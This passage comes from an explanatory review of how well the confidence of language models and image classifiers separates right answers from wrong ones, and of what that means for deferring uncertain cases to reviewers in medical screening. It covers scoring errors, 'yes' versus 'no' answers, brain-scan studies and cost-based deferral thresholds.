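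An early version of the paper reported M-ratios, which Cacioli later dropped. Naming a capital city doesn't involve choosing between two kinds of case, so the task has no d′ in the usual sense. The early analysis instead treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds of case. It then computed both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, which kept the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) close to 1 however well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected how widely confidence varied among right answers compared with wrong ones.

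The third version, from July 2026, uses the information ratio instead, the proportion of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. These are its corrected figures at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy, trivia | AUROC2, trivia | Information ratio, trivia | Information ratio, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
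| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The highest ratio on the trivia questions is 1.98 times the lowest. Every ratio is lower on Natural Questions, and the models rank in a different order. Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate but barely changed the ratio for three of them.

Cacioli found that keeping only the more confident half of the trivia answers raised accuracy, but many of the answers kept were still wrong. The error rate in that half was 26.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, 19.9% for Gemma and 17.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same figures imply that the discarded half contained 75% of the errors made by Llama-3-8B-Base, 73% of those made by Gemma and 79% of those made by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This share is more relevant to triage than the gain in accuracy, and the model with the largest gain did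 not have the largest share.

### A scorer that marked right answers wrong

Cacioli's earlier figures were badly wrong for one model because an automatic scorer had accepted only answers that matched a listed answer exactly or were spelled almost the same. The scorer often gave no credit when a model put the right name inside a full sentence, and some models write longer answers than others. Human judges checked 1,200 answers and found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

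The revised scorer also accepts any answer that contains a listed answer. This raised agreement with human judges from 0.76 to 0.86, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Measured accuracy rose for all four models, by as little as 2.7 points for Gemma and as much as 13.3 for Mistral. With the original labels, Mistral's confidence appeared to be the most informative on trivia, with a ratio of 0.328. With the corrected labels, its ratio fell to 0.206 on trivia, which placed it third, and from 0.243 to 0.085 on Natural Questions.

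Cacioli no longer claims that less accurate models have more informative confidence. That was the most striking result of the second version, where the four models' order by accuracy was exactly the reverse of their order by the information in their confidence. After relabelling, the rank correlation weakened from −1 to −0.8 on the trivia questions, which means little with only four models, and it was zero on Natural Questions. A few sentences in the third version still contradict its tables, such as one that describes Mistral as the model that benefits most from withholding answers.

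The revised scorer still makes some errors. In a further check of 630 answers, 18.4% of those it rejected were correct, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences between models in the table above may therefore still be due to the scorer.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that scoring errors unrelated to confidence pull AUROC2 towards 0.5, while errors related to confidence can push it either way. Scoring errors are often related to confidence through answer length, because many confidence measures give long answers lower scores and several common scorers also favour short answers. Confidence then appears to predict correctness partly because both scores reflect length. Santilli and colleagues compared seven scorers with human judgements of 450 answers and found that language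 models acting as judges agreed best with people.

Mistral's errors appear to be related to its confidence, because correcting them lowered its ratio by more than a third on the trivia questions. If the errors were random, they would have hidden some of the information in its confidence, and correcting them should have raised the ratio.

The effect of random errors follows from the definition of AUROC2. If *a* is the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and *b* is the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, then

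measured AUROC2 = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC2 − 0.5)

With a = 0 and b = 0.184, a true AUROC2 of 0.85 would be measured as 0.79. When errors are rare, *b* can easily be much larger. The classifier in the running example gives 9,577 correct "no" answers and misses 100 positive cases. Suppose the reference diagnoses wrongly list 1% of the negative cases as positive. About 96 of the correct "no" answers would then count as misses, and nearly half of the apparent misses would be label errors. AUROC2 for the "no" answers would lose nearly half of its margin over 0.5, even though the classifier had not changed.

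### How the model reports its confidence

How a researcher asks for confidence also matters. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same questions and varied the confidence rating scale. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those answers were right.

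Averaged over these models and a seventh, the M-ratio was 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 100, 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 20, and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5. Accuracy hardly changed. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the six main models had M-ratios between 0.43 and 0.69. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 because it, like the other models, kept its ratings near the top of the new range.

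The M-ratios are doubtful. Dai and Wang used multiple-choice questions and maths problems, and calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers received confidence above a cut-off. Cacioli stopped using the M-ratio because of this kind of overlap in the data behind the two measures. The value of 0.92 for GPT-5.2 is therefore not comparable with the values of 0.83 to 0.87 for GPT-5 on two-choice tasks.

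The accuracy figures also look low. Dai and Wang report 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, while *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports 95% for the lighter Gemini 3 Flash on a different sample. If scoring errors caused this, they would also distort the M-ratios. The preference for a few round numbers is a more reliable result because it doesn't depend on which answers are scored as correct.

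Cacioli's *Atlas* covers 33 models, which answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions each and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Twenty of them had also taken Cacioli's *Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, in which a model chooses whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Across these 20 models, the rank correlation between AUROC2 on the two tests was zero. Three Gemma 3 models made informative choices about which answers to withdraw on the battery, but their numerical ratings on MMLU were close to chance. The tests differed in both questions and response format, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, but it does suggest that a good result with one set-up is weak evidence of a good result with another.

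Even the program that reads the ratings can distort the measure. The first version of the *Atlas* reported an AUROC2 of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and classed it as a distinct kind of failure. But in 980 of 1,500 cases, the program had found no rating and entered 50 by default. Among the 518 answers with actual ratings, AUROC2 was 0.800, though these answers are not a random sample. The measure can also change without such an error. When Cacioli retested another model, GLM-5, after three months, AUROC2 on the same 598 questions rose from 0.697 to 0.759, although the correctness of the model's answers matched between the two runs on 98.5% of the questions.

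### Seven errors in a medical test

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tests a task closer to a clinical decision. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, classified 45 invented case descriptions as either probable Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive impairment related to depression. It classified each case under three versions of the prompt and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Of the 135 trials, 108 had a correct answer, and the model was right on 93.5% of those. Nazzal reports an AUROC2 of 0.873 in the comparison between models and 0.876 in the main results.

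Either value looks good, but the model made only seven errors in 108 trials (93.5% accuracy). Because each case appeared three times, these errors come from at most five different cases. All seven were Alzheimer-type cases that the model attributed to depression. Five occurred in the nine trials where moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disorder came with conflicting signs. The model was right on 44% of those nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Its confidence averaged 76% when it was right and 70% when it was wrong, so confidence was least helpful on the trials where most of the errors occurred.

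Nazzal also calculated an M-ratio of 0.31, which he treats as exploratory. The model separated the two conditions very well, with a d′ of 3.46, but its confidence reflected only a small part of the evidence behind that separation. This pattern is roughly the reverse of Mistral's result on the missing word, where the M-ratio was moderate and AUROC2 was poor. Both of Nazzal's estimates are imprecise because the model made only seven errors.

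The comparison with other models is no more reliable. GPT-5 reached an AUROC2 of 0.919, but its accuracy implies only six errors. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC2 is undefined because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. As models improve, tests of this kind need harder cases or many more cases to produce enough errors.

### Newer models and other subjects

The *Atlas*, for which Cacioli collected data in March and April 2026, reports AUROC2 values from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is chance level, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.649. Later tests on newer models give a similar spread. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about changes in satellite images, and AUROC2 was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.76 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.70 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On maths problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports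 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A method trained to estimate confidence reached 0.878 on the same problems.

Subject matter explains some of the variation. Averaged over the 33 models in the *Atlas*, AUROC2 was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). In Cacioli's earlier study, science and technology was the weakest of six subject areas for all four models. The two studies used different models and different kinds of confidence, which makes their agreement on science more convincing. But the *Atlas* can't show where a particular model is weak, because individual models' subject profiles changed a good deal when Cacioli split the questions into random halves.

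Confidence can also come from the probabilities a model assigns to the available options. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models of this type on 1,273 questions and found AUROC2 values between 0.78 and 0.90. GPT-6 Luna Decisions reached 0.895. When it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90, it was wrong 2.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Solar Decide.

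On a different task, the same type of confidence can be barely better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had such models grade texts. On one criterion, how engaging a text was, a model called Jev Choice gave the wrong verdict on 83% of 59 pairs with an average confidence of 0.72. Its AUROC2 was 0.52.

Researchers have done less work of this kind on image classifiers, which are closer to most screening systems. Trinh, Pham and colleagues measured meta-d′ for image classifiers and for models that handle both images and text in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*. They used it to help a program learn which model to trust on a given task, and the combination was more accurate than the individual models. This supports using metacognitive measures to choose between models, but the study included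 no human reviewers.

The first premise is best supported by GPT-5's results on all three two-choice tasks and Mistral's on tone, where meta-d′ was 83% to 90% of d′. Whether that counts as "nearly all the evidence" is a matter of judgement, and DeepSeek falls well short of it. The results for newer models can't settle the question because they include only AUROC2, which rises with ability as well as efficiency. None of these tests measured efficiency on a rare condition. A hospital relying on the premise would have to test its own system on its own cases, with the prompt and confidence scale it intends to use and with diagnoses that people have checked.

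## Confidence in "yes" answers and in "no" answers

The argument's second premise is that low confidence marks the errors that matter, which in screening are the misses. AUROC2 compares confidence in all right answers with confidence in all wrong ones, pooling "yes" and "no" answers. It can therefore be high because confidence is low for false alarms, even if confidence doesn't distinguish misses from correct "no" answers.

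### A score that reflects only the answer

Suppose the classifier in the running example has just two levels of confidence, high after every "no" and low after every "yes". Anyone who knows the answer also knows the confidence, so the score adds nothing. Of the 9,677 right answers, 9,577 are "no" answers, so 99% have high confidence. Of the 323 wrong answers, only the 100 misses have high confidence, or 31%. With two levels, AUROC2 follows directly from these two rates:

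AUROC2 = ½ × (1 + 0.99 − 0.31) = 0.84

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached this value on satellite images. But all 9,677 "no" answers have the same confidence, whether right or wrong, so AUROC2 among them is 0.5. It is also 0.5 among the "yes" answers.

The pooled value is high because right and wrong answers contain different proportions of "yes" and "no". Maniscalco and Lau show that the overall type-2 hit rate is an average of the rates for the two answers, weighted by each answer's share of the right answers. The overall type-2 false-alarm rate is likewise an average, weighted by each answer's share of the wrong answers. In the example, "yes" answers make up 1% of the right answers but 69% of the wrong ones, so any score that is lower for "yes" than for "no" will seem to detect errors.

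Dayan's information measure has the same weakness when an analyst applies it to all answers together. The two-level score removes 0.097 of the 0.206 bits of uncertainty about correctness, a ratio of 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the best of Cacioli's four language models on trivia questions.

The classifier's actual score x contains much more evidence. The table compares the two-level score with confidence measured as the distance of x from the decision criterion. The last row counts the misses that reviewers would find if they read the least confident tenth of the "no" answers (968 cases), choosing at random among ties.

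| | Two-level score | Distance from the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2, all answers | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| AUROC2, "yes" answers only | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| AUROC2, "no" answers only | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Misses among 968 "no" answers reviewed | 10 | 58 |

The pooled values differ by only 0.09, although one score finds almost six times as many misses as the other. Even with the better score, low-confidence "no" answers are only more likely to be misses than other "no" answers are, and about 94% of the 968 that reviewers read would be correct.

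### Which cases reviewers see first

A clinic might instead rank all 10,000 cases by the probability that the classifier's answer is right and review those with the lowest probability first. This is a natural reading of "defer the uncertain cases". In the running example, reviewers would then see only "yes" answers for a long time.

Because positives are rare, a "yes" just above the criterion has only a 13% chance of being right, while a "no" just below it has an 87% chance, the lowest of any "no" answer. Reviewers who start with the answers least likely to be right therefore reach the first "no" only after reading every "yes" with less than an 87% chance of being right. Those are the "yes" answers with scores below about 2.9, which make up 317 of the 323.

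Those 317 cases contain about 222 false alarms and 94 or 95 hits. By reviewing 3% of all cases, the clinic would find 69% of the classifier's errors, but none of its misses. The clinic sends all the "yes" answers to a reviewer anyway, so using confidence this way finds no error that the clinic would otherwise have overlooked. A more cautious classifier makes the queue longer. With the criterion at 0 instead of 1, it would give about 1,720 "yes" answers, and nearly all of them would come before the first "no".

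The confusion is between confidence that an answer is right and the risk that a case is positive. For a "yes" they are the same probability. For a "no", the risk is 1 minus the probability of being right. A "yes" and a "no" can both be 87% likely to be right, yet the first case has an 87% risk of being positive and the second a 13% risk. To find misses, the clinic should rank the "no" answers separately, from highest to lowest risk. (Ranking all cases by risk would also work, since reviewers would go through the 323 "yes" answers and then continue directly to the riskiest "no" answers.)

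A language model can rate how likely a signal is to be present or how likely its own answer is to be correct. Galvin and colleagues suggested that the first rating may give researchers information that the second does not, while Maniscalco and Lau suspect that the two may contain the same information. In triage, however, the correctness rating is useful only together with the answer, and it must be a true probability to be converted into a risk.

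### Sensitivity measured within each answer

A difference in confidence between "yes" and "no" answers does not raise meta-d′. The fit uses probabilities conditional on the answer, so it compares hits with false alarms and correct "no" answers with misses, but never correct "no" answers with false alarms.

With the two-level score, all "yes" answers have the same confidence, as do all "no" answers, so every value of meta-d′ fits the data equally well and meta-d′ can't be usefully estimated. If confidence varied randomly among the answers of each kind, right and wrong ones would have the same distribution of ratings, and meta-d′ would be 0. A classifier can therefore have a pooled AUROC2 of 0.84 and a meta-d′ of 0.

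The usual fit still estimates a single meta-d′ for both answers. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 whose confidence was noisier after "no" answers than after "yes" answers. The joint fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.17, which was between the true values for the two answers, so it overestimated metacognitive sensitivity for "no" answers and underestimated it for "yes" answers.

Their remedy, response-specific meta-d′, fits the model to one answer at a time. The log-likelihood is the same as in the joint fit, but sums only the counts for that answer. In the simulation, meta-d′ was 0.77 for "no" answers and 1.56 for "yes" answers, which is 0.39 and 0.78 of d′. The joint fit gives 0.59 of d′.

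The second premise depends on the value for "no" answers. Servajean and Servajean fitted meta-d′ to "yes" and "no" answers together, so their M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 for language models do not show how well confidence distinguishes wrong "no" answers from correct ones. This matters most for their missing-word task, the only one of the three that involves detection.

### Why "no" answers may be different

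In people, confidence is often a poorer guide to correctness after "no" than after "yes". In *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020) had 35 participants perform two tasks in a brain scanner. Participants judged whether a striped pattern was present in visual noise in the detection task, and which way a pattern was tilted in the discrimination task. The tasks were about equally hard, with accuracies of 75% and 76%.

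In the detection task, confidence separated right from wrong answers better after "yes" than after "no". In the tilt task, this separation didn't differ between the two answers. Only "no" answers showed a clear drop in separation compared with the tilt task. Participants gave the highest of six confidence ratings to 46% of their "yes" answers and 26% of their "no" answers.

Mazor and colleagues point out that people can have direct evidence that a pattern is present, but not that it is absent. To be sure of a "no", they may have to judge whether they would have noticed the pattern if it had been there, which depends on how hard the task is and how closely they were paying attention. A person or language model checking a scan for a small lesion faces a similar problem. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* also analyses "yes" and "no" answers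 separately. People's meta-d′ for "yes" answers correlated weakly between a visual task and a memory task (0.24), while the correlation for "no" answers was not reliable (0.15). These correlations are too close to show a real difference between "yes" and "no" answers.

A low value for "no" answers can occur even when the observer has wasted no evidence. The standard fit assumes equal variance, which may be false if some tumours are obvious and others barely visible. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose scores varied more for positive cases and whose confidence used the score fully. The standard analysis estimated d′ at 1.7 and response-specific meta-d′ at 1.05 for "no" and 2.40 for "yes". The ratio for "no" answers was therefore 0.62, which made them look inefficient although the observer had wasted no evidence.

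This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to explain or repair the weakness. Maniscalco's software page, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, recommends the response-specific analysis when the two answers differ in kind, as "yes, I saw it" and "no, I didn't" do. It advises users to keep the equal-variance assumption unless they can estimate the variances without confidence ratings, for example by changing the base rate or the payoffs. A clinic that only wants to know how well confidence identifies misses can use AUROC2 among the "no" answers, which needs no assumption about variances.

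### Missed findings on chest X-rays

Image classifiers don't necessarily share the human weakness. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two classifiers on chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied their training data and from sites in the United States and Vietnam. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions, one for each possible finding on each image. A finding counted as a "yes" if its score exceeded a threshold, and the score's distance from that threshold served as confidence.

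Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the classifier and the site. For the DenseNet-121 classifier, AUROC2 at the three sites was between 0.61 and 0.69 among flagged findings and between 0.70 and 0.84 among unflagged ones. Confidence was therefore more informative about misses than about false alarms. The same is true in the running example, where AUROC2 is 0.87 among unflagged cases and 0.73 among flagged ones. In that example, the difference arises only because the criterion is far above the average negative case.

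The figures for missed findings may be too favourable because they combine up to 12 different findings. If a classifier's scores are far below its threshold for rare findings and nearer to it for common ones, its confidence will partly reflect which finding it is assessing. Pooling "yes" and "no" answers creates the same problem. Chapagai and colleagues saw this effect when they tried to detect wrong flags from heatmaps of the areas that influenced DenseNet-121. At the Vietnamese site, the heatmap score was 0.62 across all findings but only 0.53 for the median finding.

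Questions can have a similar effect. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) trained a program to predict, from the text of the questions alone, whether a model would answer questions about medical images correctly. Some questions are easier than others, so the program could rank right answers above wrong ones, and it did this better than a confidence estimator that had learned from the model's internal states on ordinary photographs. But the program was much less useful for choosing answers to accept without review, and on two of the three sets of questions it could not guarantee an error rate below 20% for any group of answers.

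Confidence can also be high where misses are most common. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) divided chest X-rays into four groups by how sensitive the models were to small changes in the image. In the most sensitive group, recall (the share of positive cases found) was 25 to 30 percentage points lower than in the more stable groups. Yet average confidence was highest in this group, especially for negatives. The ordinary AUROC was also highest there, because positive cases still tended to score above negative ones, even though many positive cases fell below the common threshold.

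### Stated confidence on brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of the second premise for language models. The test covered eight vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Two were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each model saw a single slice from a brain MRI scan, answered whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

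Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. Among these slices, 840 (70%) were positive and 366 were negative. The other 2,682 slices came from 100 healthy volunteers, and the researchers counted them all as negative.

In this design, a system accepts an answer when the model's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise refers the slice to a clinician. The error budget is the largest permitted share of wrong answers among those accepted. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every threshold for each model and recorded the highest coverage (the share of all slices whose answers were accepted) that kept the error rate within the budget.

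With a budget of 5%, no threshold worked for any model on the glioma patients. With 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and every other model 2.5% or less. Yet the models were confident. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, had an average stated confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the positive slices. Average confidence also changed little with lesion size. For Qwen3.6-27B, it rose only from 95% for the smallest lesions to 96% for the largest, while the share of lesions the model found nearly doubled.

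An earlier audit, *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), found similar overconfidence in six of the eight models. On a wider set of questions about brain scans, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

Coverage was low partly because the models' confidence was poor and partly because they were poor at finding tumours. The reported hit and false-alarm rates give them a d′ of between about 0.1 and 0.8 on the glioma patients. Under the equal-variance model, an ideal observer with Gemma-4-12B's d′ of 0.83 could keep only about 3% of the slices with a 5% budget and 18% with a 10% budget. Gemma-4-12B kept more than that at 10%, so its result is not evidence of inefficient confidence. Qwen3.6-27B's stated confidence allowed it to keep no slices at the 10% budget, whereas an ideal observer with its d′ of 0.75 could have kept about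 13%.

The reference labels are also open to doubt. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues derived them from masks, which are outlines of abnormal tissue that specialists had drawn using several types of scan. An abnormality inside a mask may not be visible on the one image the model saw, and tissue outside the mask may show effects of treatment. Some answers counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable. The researchers repeated the analysis with only slices that had large lesions and negative slices at least 10 millimetres from any mask. Even then, no threshold met the 5% budget for any of the four models they tested. However, Gemma-4-12B's coverage rose to 31% at a 10% budget, and GLM-4.6V-Flash's rose from 2.5% to 56% at a 20% budget, so the results for looser budgets depend heavily on the choice of slices.

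The researchers also chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. This makes a coverage of zero more convincing, because they found no suitable threshold even with that information, but positive values such as 24.4% probably overstate the coverage for new patients. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested how often thresholds fail on new data by choosing ones that kept the error rate at or below 20% on half of their questions. On the other half, the error rate exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 combinations of model, confidence measure and question set.

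### Where the correlation comes from

To find out why confidence was such a poor guide, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split its covariance with correctness into three parts. Covariance is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let q be the share of "yes" answers. Then

Cov(confidence, correctness) = q(1 − q) × (M₁ − M₀) × (A₁ − A₀) + q × Cov₁ + (1 − q) × Cov₀

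M₁ and M₀ are the average confidence in "yes" and "no" answers, and A₁ and A₀ are the shares of those answers that are right. Cov₁ and Cov₀ are the covariances within the "yes" answers and within the "no" answers.

The product before the first plus sign is the answer term. It is positive when the answer the model gives more confidently is also more often right. The factor q(1 − q) makes it largest when the two answers are equally common. The Cov₁ term is positive when hits have higher confidence than false alarms, and the Cov₀ term is positive when correct "no" answers have higher confidence than misses. Only the Cov₀ term shows whether confidence can help find misses.

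For the two-level score in the running example, where high confidence is 1 and low confidence is 0, the last two terms are zero, so the answer term alone produces a correlation of 0.68 between confidence and correctness.

Gemma-4-12B comes close to this pattern. Over both populations, its average confidence was 96.9% for hits, 97.0% for false alarms, and 90.5% for both correct "no" answers and misses. The model was more confident when it answered "yes", but on average it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The averages can miss a useful group of very confident answers, and such a group may explain how the model kept a quarter of the slices at the 10% budget. In all four models for which the researchers had such averages, confidence differed more between "yes" and "no" answers than between right and wrong instances of the same answer.

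Among the healthy volunteers, every "no" is right and every "yes" is wrong. Correctness therefore doesn't vary within either answer, and the sign of the correlation between confidence and correctness shows only which answer the model gives more confidently. For Gemma-4-12B the correlation was −0.82. Among the glioma patients, all eight models' "yes" answers were right more often than their "no" answers, so the answer term has the opposite sign if a model is more confident in the same answer in both populations. The measured correlation changed sign for all eight models, although for two of them it was close to zero. Combining the populations gave Gemma-4-12B a correlation of −0.46, which doesn't describe either population.

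Sabbaghziarani and colleagues treat this explanation as exploratory because some of their averages mix the two populations. For InternVL2.5-8B, a small difference in confidence within answers worked against it. The patients' scans also differed from the volunteers' in more than disease. For example, the skull had been removed only from the patients' images.

To isolate the effect of the case mix, the researchers held each model's hit and false-alarm rates fixed and reweighted the patients' slices to vary the share of positives from 10% to 90%. The share of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 17% when 70% of the slices were positive, as in the original data, to 81% when 10% were. The answer term changed sign when about half of the slices were positive. This follows from Bayes' rule and needs no change in the model or the scanner, but it doesn't show how a threshold chosen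 for one case mix would perform in another.

Validating a system only on healthy people could be badly misleading. InternVL2.5-8B answered "no" for 96% of the volunteers' slices, so it met the 5% budget on those slices without deferring any. But it missed 58% of the patients' positive slices.

### A rule that ignores confidence

If confidence mostly reflects whether the answer is "yes" or "no", a system may do as well by using the answer alone. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested a rule that accepts all "yes" answers, all "no" answers or all answers, whichever gives the highest coverage within the budget. The table shows the results for the glioma patients at a 20% budget.

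| Model | Positive slices found | Negative slices answered "no" | Coverage using confidence | Coverage using the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 98% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 81% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 70% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 57% | 2.5% | 0% |
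| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 60% | 57.8% | 0% |

The simpler rule kept more slices for Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B. This can happen because the same confidence threshold applies to both "yes" and "no" answers. MedGemma-4B appears more confident in its "no" answers, only 38% of which were right, so any threshold low enough to keep most of its fairly reliable "yes" answers also keeps many wrong "no" answers.

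Confidence did better than the simpler rule for Qwen3.6-27B, but the comparison makes confidence look more useful than it was. About 20.2% of this model's "yes" answers were wrong, just over the 20% budget, so the simpler rule had to reject them all. A confidence threshold brought the error rate below 20% by leaving out a small number of slices.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues recommend that developers tabulate confidence for each outcome in each population and require a confidence threshold to outperform the rule that ignores confidence. They also recommend choosing the threshold on separate subjects and checking it in every population the system will serve.

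A model could do well on this test and still be unsuitable for triage, because the error budget weights a missed tumour the same as a false alarm, and coverage counts accepted "yes" and "no" answers equally. At the 20% budget, all the errors among the answers accepted at Gemma-4-12B's threshold were false alarms, which suggests that it accepted almost only "yes" answers. A system that clears negative cases would need reliable "no" answers, but at least 54% of every model's "no" answers were wrong among these patients.

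## Miss costs and the choice of a deferral threshold

The third premise is that some deferral threshold catches enough misses without giving reviewers more cases than they can handle. How many is enough depends on how much harm a miss does. Older research on classifiers that may decline to answer derives the threshold from this harm.

### Chow's reject rule

Under the standard rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, a classifier should decline a case when the expected cost of its best answer is higher than the cost of declining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule's setting as one where each wrong answer has a cost and each refusal has a fixed cost.

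*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, and suppose every error costs 1 and declining costs c. The classifier answers "yes" when p is above 1 − c, answers "no" when p is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, it declines cases with p between 20% and 80%. Cases at 88% and 96% both get a "yes", so the exact value of p matters only near the thresholds.

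In this form, with c = 0.2, the rule would defer none of the 100 misses in the running example, because no case with a "no" answer has a p above 13%. The rule treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, which is rarely true in screening.

The rule also leaves out what happens to a case after the classifier declines it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) therefore separates the cost of calling an expert from the loss from the expert's errors. Deferral is then worthwhile when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of the call.

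### The rule for triage

Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of one review. Se is the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the reviewer recognises, and Sp is the reviewer's specificity, the share of negative cases that the reviewer correctly dismisses. For a case with probability p of being positive, the expected costs are:

cost of clearing = p × M

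cost of reviewing = r + p × (1 − Se) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × F

The last two terms are the reviewer's expected misses and false alarms. Setting the two costs equal and solving for p gives the deferral threshold:

p* = [r + (1 − Sp) × F] / [Se × M + (1 − Sp) × F]

Review is worth its cost when p is above p*. The derivation assumes that p is an accurate probability and that the reviewer is equally likely to err on every positive case.

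Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a false alarm costs 5 times as much as a review. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a review, the deferral threshold is 1.25/45.25, or about 2.8%. If a miss costs 500 times as much, the threshold is 1.25/450.25, or about 0.28%.

In the running example, p follows from the score x by Bayes' rule. The odds that a case is positive are e²ˣ/49, where 49 is the number of negative cases for each positive one. The two thresholds therefore correspond to scores of 0.17 and −1.00, with these results for the 10,000 cases:

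| | Miss cost 50 | Miss cost 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral threshold | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Cases reviewed | 1,350 | 5,080 |
| Positive cases reviewed, of 200 | 160 | 195 |
| Positive cases cleared | 40 | 5 |
| Positive cases that reviewers miss | 16 | 20 |
| Total cost | 4,470 | 18,370 |

All 323 "yes" answers are above both thresholds, so reviewers see them in either case. They also read about 1,030 "no" answers with a miss cost of 50, and about 4,760 with a miss cost of 500. The extra 3,730 reviews reach only 36 more positive cases, or one in 104. Reading 104 answers to reach one more positive case is worthwhile if a miss counts as much as 500 reviews, but not if it counts as much as 50.

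Both columns describe the same classifier, with a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 1, so the clinic cannot determine from either measure which column applies. If a miss costs 50 and the clinic uses the threshold for 500, its total cost is 68% higher than with the correct threshold. If a miss costs 500 and the clinic uses the threshold for 50, its total cost is 62% higher.

### Better confidence at a higher cost

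*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies nearly the same rule to real data. A fixed classifier used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. For illustration, the paper sets the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at 3 times. With a perfect reviewer, a "no" then needs review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "yes" when that chance exceeds 33%.

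Yu and colleagues compared the classifier's own confidence with a second program that estimated the risk of error from six kinds of signal, such as disagreement between models. The second program ranked errors better, with an AUROC2 of 0.889 against 0.869. But it led to a higher cost per day, 0.567 against 0.416, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. They point out that the program had to estimate risks close to 1% from only 1,195 examples. About 8% of those were errors, so it had roughly 100 errors to learn from.

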